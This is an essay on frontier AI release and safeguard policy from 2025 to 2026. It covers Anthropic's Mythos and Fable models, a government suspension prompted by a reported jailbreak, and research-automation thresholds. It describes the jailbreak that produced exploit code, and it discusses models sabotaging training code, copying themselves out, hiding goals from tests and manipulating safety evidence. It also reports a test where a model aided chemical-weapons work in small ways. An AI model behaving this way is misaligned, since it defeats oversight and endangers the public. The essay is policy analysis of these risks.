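On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that would use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

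Anthropic said explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to keep the finished model from the public. It did so on its own judgement, although the policy, which it had written for dangerous models, would have allowed it to sell this one. A sceptic could see this as a failure of the policy, while a more charitable reading is that the danger lay in a field the policy's thresholds did not cover. On either reading, the existence of a published trigger did not determine what Anthropic did in this case.

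Roughly 50 partners had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when the company began extending the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic did not plan to release the Preview itself to everyone, but it said in a passage quoted by Willison that its eventual goal was for users to deploy models of that class safely at scale.

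The public waited 63 days for such a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer, more capable one in two forms, which it described as configurations of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and went only to a few trusted partners.

The cybersecurity filters were probably not ready for the public in April. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It would be unlikely to have done this if the filters had been finished in April. The 63 days are therefore the closest thing in these cases to a delayed release, but they are not a precise measure of delay, because Anthropic never set a date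 for the Preview's general release and customers eventually received a different model.

Limited access reduced what the world lost from the delay, because defenders could use the model while everyone else waited. It probably did little to replace Anthropic's lost sales, because the programme included $100 million in usage credits. It also didn't stop the company from finishing a more capable successor.

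### The withdrawal of June 2026

Fable 5 was on the market for three days. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a report describing how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

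The government then used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may sell or send abroad. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone by about ten that night.

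The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Anthropic's 2025 release gate had withheld a model only from customers.

Advance notice had not protected Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release date several times and that the government had not objected. Advance notice, including the kind Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy, offers little protection if officials who raised no objection can change their minds three days after the launch.

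The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed in any way that mattered. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company had dismissed the report as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

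Anthropic's comparison is persuasive about this bypass, although the company did the testing itself. If an attacker can get the same help from an older model, withdrawing the newer one won't stop them from getting it. The comparison is less reassuring about bypasses that nobody had found, and officials had little time to look for those before they acted.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

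In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If cybersecurity filters are as quick to repair as the biology filters of 2025, review and negotiation took more of the 19 days than the repair did.

Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Unfinished filters were therefore probably not the obstacle. As Anthropic pointed out, governments had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before they step in. In 2025 the company had at least had a written standard to work towards, though it wrote and edited that standard itself.

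### GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access, each with government approval. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected restrictions this severe.

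OpenAI could have released the model to everyone under its own rules. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI judged that Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach Critical, the Preparedness Framework's top level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also spent several weeks hardening the safeguards and had used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

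OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, so some of the restriction may have been voluntary. Altman's remark suggests that most of it was not. OpenAI also wrote that this sort of government process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI continued testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide the timing. The official cited the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

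Conner answered this defence in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner is a vice president at the think tank, which is strongly critical of the administration. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later requests were voluntary in name only. OpenAI accepted the request two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's product, which supports this argument. But OpenAI also wanted good relations with the administration while the permanent rules were being worked out, and no developer has tested what would happen if it refused. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said that the government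 should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

One official gave Axios a different reason for review, and it matters more for timing. The official said models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration so that it could ensure the government's own national security systems were hardened enough. If that is the test, the wait depends on how quickly public agencies can secure their systems. A developer could do little to shorten it by starting early on its own safeguards, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4.

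After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with testing. These steps should make sudden holds less likely, but they could also make delays harder to see, because a developer that allows a month for government testing before it announces a release date will appear to release on time.

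### Where the 2025 activation fits

| Case | What prompted action | Were the safeguards ready? | Who decided | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological threshold not ruled out | Yes, with gaps | Anthropic | No visible delay |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible High capability in biology | Yes, with some parts unfinished | OpenAI | No visible delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Jump in capabilities, especially in cybersecurity | Probably not for general use | Anthropic | About 50 partners at first; public got a filtered successor after 63 days |
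| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | Yes, in Anthropic's view | US government | Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days; Mythos 5 partly restored after 14 |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government concern about cybersecurity | Yes, in OpenAI's view | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies for 13 days, then general release |

Anthropic's 2025 activation most resembles OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted on a danger they could not confirm, prepared filters in advance and judged for themselves whether the filters were good enough. The danger was biological in both cases, which made the choice easier because few customers ask about growing viruses. A filter can block much of that work without most people noticing.

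Cybersecurity is much closer to what customers pay for. Finding a flaw in a program is part of both attacking it and ordinary debugging, and Anthropic had to accept far more mistaken refusals with Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. A cybersecurity filter can be strong enough to stop attackers long before it is accurate enough for a commercial product. This is probably one reason Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 to everyone at once but limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. The 2025 activation is therefore a poor guide to release timing when the dangerous skill is also the product's main use.

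The 2025 ASL-3 activation has least in common with the two government interventions. The developers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 considered their safeguards sufficient, but that judgement did not determine the release date the way Anthropic's had in May 2025.

The delays of 13 and 19 days are also the only ones outsiders can measure with any confidence, because the public knows when each developer was ready to sell and when the government lifted its hold. Only the developers know when Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were ready to sell, so the table cannot show that self-imposed safeguards cause less delay than government holds.

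## What would a research automation trigger have required, and had ASL-3 already supplied it?

Anthropic's policy already contained two research automation triggers when the company released Claude Opus 4. The lower one, AI R&D-4, required the same security standard that Anthropic had just activated because of biological weapons. If a Claude model had become able to do a junior researcher's job that summer, Anthropic would already have met the security part of its obligations.

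Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could speed up AI progress enough that one year brought as much as two had before.

| Obligation | AI R&D-4 | AI R&D-5 | State in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | ASL-3 | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | ASL-3 active, ASL-4 not yet specified |
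| Written case that misalignment risks are acceptable | Required | Expected | Not written |
| ASL-3 filters against misuse | Not required | Not specified | Running, for biological weapons only |

Anthropic had therefore already met the security part of the AI R&D-4 requirements. This mattered most for training, where ASL-3 security was the only condition, so a model at AI R&D-4 would probably not have forced Anthropic to pause work on its successor.

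The other half of the requirement was a written argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, with evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the monitoring around it. ASL-3 supplied little of this. Its filters would not detect an AI agent inside Anthropic inserting a flaw into training code. Some of its security controls do help, since a limit on outbound data slows a model trying to copy itself out just as it slows a human thief. But Anthropic considered sabotage from within a greater danger than theft at AI R&D-4, so by its own account the half it built first was the less relevant one.

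The May 2025 work supplied only a small part of what AI R&D-5 would have required. Anthropic had yet to build defences against states that target it, and it expected that even ASL-4 security might not be enough. More than a year later, its model weights were still under ASL-3 security, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment.

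### A checkpoint before the thresholds

It is hard to test whether a model can replace a researcher, so Anthropic set an easier checkpoint first, which was whether the model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. If it could not, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out.

By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the thresholds themselves, but it would not have to activate any safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had treated similar abilities, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It made them a checkpoint instead in October 2024 because it no longer believed that the levels it had first considered called for ASL-3.

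This is a sensible design for a safeguard with a long lead time, because work starts before the safeguard is required. It also gave Anthropic a second reason to finish ASL-3 security in 2025 or soon afterwards, even if Claude Opus 4 had performed very poorly at biology. An estimate of what the weapons threshold cost the company should therefore not include all of the security work.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

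Anthropic defined AI R&D-5 in effective compute, its measure that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated the pace from 2018 to 2024 by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

- 4.2 times for the computing power used to train leading models
- 2.8 times for more efficient algorithms
- 3 times for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools

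The threshold was met if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow about 1,000-fold within a year. This is equivalent to two years of growth in one, at a rate of about 35 times a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35.28). Two such years multiply to 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Effective compute that grows 35-fold a year doubles about every ten weeks, and at the AI R&D-5 pace it doubles every five. At that faster pace, the fourfold increase that required a new month-long round of full tests would have come every ten weeks instead of every twenty.

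The figure is uncertain because it depends on a factor of 3 that Anthropic called an informal estimate, and squaring that factor magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2, the threshold would be about 550 times a year, and with a factor of 4, about 2,200.

Anthropic described AI R&D-5 as a model's ability to *cause* dramatic acceleration, but the number it attached covers growth from any source, including a burst of spending on data centres. Automated research would probably speed up algorithmic progress before it increased the supply of chips. If the supply of computing power kept growing at 4.2 times a year, doubling the pace of overall progress would require the other two factors to contribute growth of almost 300 times a year instead of 8.4. Methods would then have to improve at about 2.7 times their old pace.

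### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was not near any of these requirements. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model fixed an average of 16.6 of 42 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software faults. The threshold was half. On one of Anthropic's own research tasks, speeding up the code that trains a small language model, Claude Opus 4 made the code a little under three times as fast, short of the threshold of four times.

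The most direct evidence on AI R&D-4 was a staff survey. Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether Claude Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and none thought so. The sample was tiny, and all four worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. These limitations hardly mattered in May 2025, because the answer was clearly no and the other tests gave the same result. The survey became a weak point later, when the other tests stopped being useful.

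### From tests to sabotage risk reports

Before it had to, Anthropic practised meeting the half of the AI R&D-4 requirements that ASL-3 had not supplied. In the summer of 2025, it wrote a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act on its own in ways that led to catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the report on 28 October and described it as practice for obligations that might come later. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. An internal Anthropic team reviewed the report, as did METR in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

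(The pilot confusingly calls the threshold "ASL-4 AI R&D", although AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security.)

The pilot shows roughly how long a safeguard of this kind takes to prepare. Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October, 67 days after it stopped collecting evidence on 20 August. Nobody was waiting for the report, so a team in a hurry could probably have finished sooner. But a company that started its first such report only after a model failed its tests could easily have delayed the launch. Anthropic avoided this by starting early, as it had with ASL-3.

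The tests did become less useful. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic had anticipated this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It promised then to produce a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its case for safety would not rest on the threshold judgement alone.

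Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes a three-step argument. First, experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Second, alignment tests found no dangerous, coherent goals in this model. Third, the model was probably not capable enough to have hidden such goals from the tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The third step is the most fragile, because a model able to replace researchers would presumably no longer have that weakness.

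The report at least admitted that, in some tests where the model operated a computer, it had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways", as quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

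METR was less satisfied with how Anthropic had handled automated research in its first general Risk Report, published later that month. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately shown it. Models now did so well on most of the autonomy tests that the scores revealed little. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the staff survey, in which one respondent had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

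### Did Anthropic repeat the precaution of 2025?

ASL-3 had supplied only part of what a research automation trigger would have required. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it treated the model as though it had. In February 2026 it said it could rule out AI R&D-4, though with difficulty, but it still did most of what crossing that threshold would have required. The required security was already in place, and the sabotage report covered much of what the required written case would have covered.

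Anthropic's determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 looks generous. The burden of proof in version 2.2 still applied, and a test that every new model passes cannot provide strong evidence that a model lacks the relevant skills. By the standard Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4 in biology, it should arguably have treated Opus 4.6 as past the threshold. The case is closer to that of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared based on its own judgement when some of the scores were ambiguous.

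Conceding that the model had crossed the threshold would have required little of Anthropic. It would have had to check that the model was far enough below AI R&D-5 and treat its sabotage report as a policy requirement, which critics could then check against the policy's wording. One argument for Anthropic's approach is that a report on how a model might do damage addresses the danger directly, whereas the "entry-level researcher" threshold is rather arbitrary.

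The question soon lapsed. Fourteen days after the announcement, version 3.0 replaced the whole system, and AI R&D-4 went with it.

### A higher and narrower threshold

Anthropic has since revised the research threshold several times:

| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | AI R&D-4: replacing one entry-level researcher. AI R&D-5: two years of progress in one |
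| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers, or doubling the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same two routes, but the doubling must plausibly be due largely to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

Anthropic has dropped the lower trigger but kept the misalignment half of it in another form. It now assesses misalignment risk in a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has reached the research threshold. This is an improvement, because the obligation no longer depends on a finding that is hard to make. But the policy no longer addresses the stage when AI can replace some researchers and not others. Anthropic conceded in version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

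In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant doubling the pace of aggregate progress, not researchers' productivity. Five days later, it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Autonomy Threat Models*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the suite. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. It concluded that the model had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model, because making staff about four times as productive does not double the speed of progress.

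That reasoning is sound but incomplete. Researchers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and each further idea tends to bring a smaller gain. But the choice of interpretation mattered a great deal, because a fourfold gain would easily have met a threshold defined by productivity.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI tools double it and restore the old pace. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but an outsider sees an unchanged trend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not count this case, because a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect a runaway one. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive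 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A developer under version 3.4 could hand over much of its research to AI without meeting the threshold. That is defensible if the threshold is meant to warn of runaway progress, but it would be a poor rule for anyone worried about how much of the research humans still do or understand.

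The staff-replacement route is also demanding. Models would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, whereas replacing one junior employee would have been enough under AI R&D-4.

Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. The rule that put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 therefore no longer applies to automated research, where the evidence is at least as unclear.

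Meeting the threshold now has different consequences as well. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical internal AI development work, examine its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties. It promises to get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold, and to delay development in some situations that depend on what competitors are doing. Security against the strongest state attackers, the part of AI R&D-5's requirements that the ASL-3 work had left undone, is now a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

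thezvi objected in August that Anthropic was not close to completing the planned measures and that they would not be enough anyway. Better security protects against thieves, but it does little about a dangerous concentration of power or about progress too fast for society to absorb.

### Has any model met it?

In August 2026 Anthropic still judged that its models had not met the research automation trigger. Its second Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use and considered somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, after arguing in the February report that it was very low. It believed AI had made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, and was less confident of this than before, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)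 also reported.

By then Anthropic had built a new test, CoBench, to replace those that had become too easy for models. It consists of problems that came up in the company's own work and that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. thezvi gives the scores as 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

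The order of the scores suggests that they are too imprecise for fine comparisons. Mythos Preview scored higher than the newer Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had removed the problems Mythos Preview was best at. Diagnosing a fault that someone has already found and fixed is also only part of a researcher's job, which includes deciding which problems are worth working on.

In the same report, Anthropic said it most fears effective compute growing by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. It treats a doubling of the normal pace as an early warning of this. How much warning that gives depends on the normal pace, so Anthropic needs a good estimate of it. If effective compute still normally grows about 35-fold a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, making it 1,225-fold, which is already in the danger range. In a worked example in version 3.4, Anthropic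 assumed normal growth of 9-fold a year, and doubling that pace gives only 81-fold.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

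Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated each one was. Using Claude to grade its own contribution is an obvious weakness, though the jump since February is too large for grading errors alone to explain easily.

The 26 per cent does not directly measure progress on either route to the threshold. Replacing the whole research staff would require close to full autonomy across all the work. As for pace, if the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, all the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people must still supervise and experiments must still run.

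METR, which had access to a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data, was more concerned about the summer's models than Anthropic had been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Under the 2025 burden of proof, such doubt might have been enough to trigger safeguards.

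Five days later Anthropic changed its position. In an earlier amendment to the prospectus for its planned public share offering, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, filed on 10 November, it "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

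The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 allows for this, since a doubling that Anthropic only expects can count.

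The threshold is therefore met, but Anthropic does not treat its newest released model as past it, which leaves a gap in the policy. Anthropic requires outside review of Risk Reports that cover "highly capable" models, which it defines as models it concludes have crossed the research threshold. On a literal reading, a determination about the company's pace does not make any existing model highly capable, so the review would not be mandatory until Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed. The promises to delay development are slightly broader, because they also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic or a competitor will develop soon.

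## Would a research automation trigger slow development?

Anthropic had a published rule that called for stronger safeguards. It built them and released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with no visible delay. This precedent could reassure developers that a similar rule for AI systems that automate AI research might cause just as little delay.

This inference relies on conditions that made ASL-3 manageable. One company could implement the safeguards on its own, and most of the security work followed practices that other companies already used. Anthropic had about one model generation of warning, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The safeguards were required before a finished model could be released to customers, so the likely result of finishing them late was a delayed release.

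A modest trigger such as AI R&D-4 would have been easy to comply with, at least on security, because it required the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic already had. AI R&D-5 would have been much harder, because it concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and so would have taken effect just when models were improving fastest.

### Could one company build the safeguards?

AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect model weights from theft by states. For its current research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund treat SL4 as a new name for the old ASL-4 security standard.

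The recommendations on insiders go well beyond ASL-3. A developer should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had just exempted itself from defending the weights against employees who could reach the systems that process them.

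A developer should also make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind that case and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Most of the 100 or so ASL-3 controls came from established security practice, but developers have far less established practice to draw on for this problem.

Holden Karnofsky thinks a target works well when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target, and many departments worked hard on it. He writes that the urgency was gone when Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement would not take effect soon.

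In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He saw only two plausible ways to protect the weights from state-backed programmes by then. One was to pause AI development, potentially for years. The other was to prioritise security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying models only in very limited settings.

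Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Karnofsky gives no schedule or budget. The published support for it is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic illustrates the scale of the problem with RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But SL5 is a level above what the old policy explicitly required at AI R&D-5, so RAND's judgement doesn't show that ASL-4 was unachievable, though Anthropic had warned that ASL-4 might not be enough.

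### What happens when the warning time halves?

Even achievable safeguards can be late if models arrive faster. If the lead time and the warning time in 2025 were both 87 days, the upper end of the range, the slip is zero. If AI then doubles the pace of development, so that the next model is ready in about 44 days, but its safeguards still take 87, the slip is 87 − 44 = 43 days.

Every later generation also slips by 43 days if it needs new safeguards and a separate team starts on them when work on the model starts. With only one team, which must finish one set before it begins the next, the delays pile up. The effect on development depends on which gate applies. Here is the third model in the series under three arrangements, counting from the day work on the first began:

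| Arrangement | Third model finished | Third model released | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate, a team for each model | Day 132 | Day 175 | 43 days |
| Release gate, one team | Day 132 | Day 261 | 129 days |
| Training gate as well, one team | Day 218 | Day 261 | 43 days |

With one team, customers get the third model on day 261 with or without a training gate. Researchers inside the company can use it from day 132 under the release gate alone, but must wait another 86 days if there is also a training gate. Development continues at its doubled pace under the release gate alone, while the training gate holds the company to one generation every 87 days, its pace before AI sped up the work. Because the training gate also has the smaller slip, a regulator who measured only slips would conclude that it was the lighter rule.

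The example simplifies the training gate by assuming that no new run can start until the last model's safeguards are ready. Version 2.2 let a run begin and required a pause only when the new model caught up with the old one, which would shorten the wait. The example also assumes that every generation needs new protection, but Anthropic built ASL-3 once and has extended and repaired it for later models, so only the first model faced the full lead time. If one high standard for research automation also covered many generations, the trigger would cause a single delay, though possibly a very long one.

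A company can also lengthen its warning time by starting early, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has had research thresholds in its policy since October 2024, so the general danger is no surprise. The specific warning was much shorter, with only one amendment to the company's prospectus between warning that it might soon meet the threshold and announcing that it had.

### Which safeguards can AI speed up?

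The fixed 87-day lead time used so far is too pessimistic, because a model good enough to accelerate AI research should also accelerate some research on safeguards.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

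The 2.3 measures computing power and not days. A team that needs fewer experiments will finish sooner if it was waiting for experiments, but not if it was waiting for a cloud partner to sign off a change. Suppose, generously, that AI makes part of the safeguards work 2.3 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. To get the whole job under 44 days, the part that AI cannot shorten must take no more than about 10 days:

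| Days that AI cannot shorten | Speed-up needed on the rest of the 87 days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 2.8 times |
| 30 | 4.1 times |
| 40 | 12 times |
| 44 or more | No speed-up is enough |

Classifiers are a good candidate for acceleration. Anthropic already generated their training data with language models in 2025, and could retrain one in under an hour. Ordinary security code is another good candidate. So are mathematical proofs that a program has a certain security property, since a computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

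Human testing is slower. Anthropic's first bug bounty on the classifiers ran for two months in 2024, and the public challenge of February 2025 lasted a week. But some of this work may be automated. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks before GPT-5.6, and one of Anthropic's published goals is to develop an attack-testing method, probably heavily automated, that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. If that succeeds, automated testing might do in days what takes people weeks.

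Outside audits have not sped up so far. Anthropic's second Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July 2026, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic released newer models four days after that. Reviewers can use AI too, but they must still negotiate access, question staff and decide whom to believe. They also have reason to be wary of help from the model they are reviewing.

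Hardware is likely to be slower still. If defending against a state requires redesigned chips or a different kind of data centre, the schedule depends on manufacturing and construction. Trials with human participants are also limited by how fast people can work, as the 2025 laboratory trial of novices was. A controlled comparison of researchers working with and without AI would be easier to run than a laboratory trial, but participants would still need weeks to do realistic work.

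Faster safeguards research does not help if model development accelerates equally. The AI tools that help security engineers also help the people training the next model, which is why the warning time got shorter. If AI halves both the warning time and the time needed to build safeguards, the slip in the release date stays at zero. The slip grows only where safeguards involve more work that AI cannot speed up than model development does. Development also involves some of this work, because training runs need chips and time. Classifiers could plausibly keep pace with model development, but state-proof security and independent review seem very likely to fall behind.

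### Why a release gate may not bind

A chatbot that could help build a biological weapon is dangerous mainly because strangers can use it, so blocking its release removes most of the danger, along with most of the revenue. But a model that automates AI research is most valuable, and arguably most dangerous, when used by the company that made it, which can run thousands of copies on its own projects without selling access to anyone.

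A release gate would not have affected Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use in the summer of 2026. The gate might even make matters worse, because a developer barred from selling a model would still have good reason to use it internally, and competitors and the public would know less about what it could do. Losing sales would leave the developer with less money for computing power, but a rich developer could absorb that loss for months.

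A training gate is closer to the activity that causes concern than a release gate is. If it had applied to Model 2, Anthropic would have had to stop training any model as capable until its security met the standard. But Anthropic could still have used Model 2 during the pause to find better algorithms, test them on small models and write code for the next large run. Once training resumed, this work would probably help development recover some of the lost time.

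Stopping that would require a rule on internal use. The rule might cap how much research a model may do, or forbid it from working on its successors until the safeguards are ready. Neither version 2.2 nor its replacement contained such a rule. It would slow development more directly than anything in the 2025 policy, but it would be very hard to enforce from outside, because someone would have to monitor what a company was running on its own computers.

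### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

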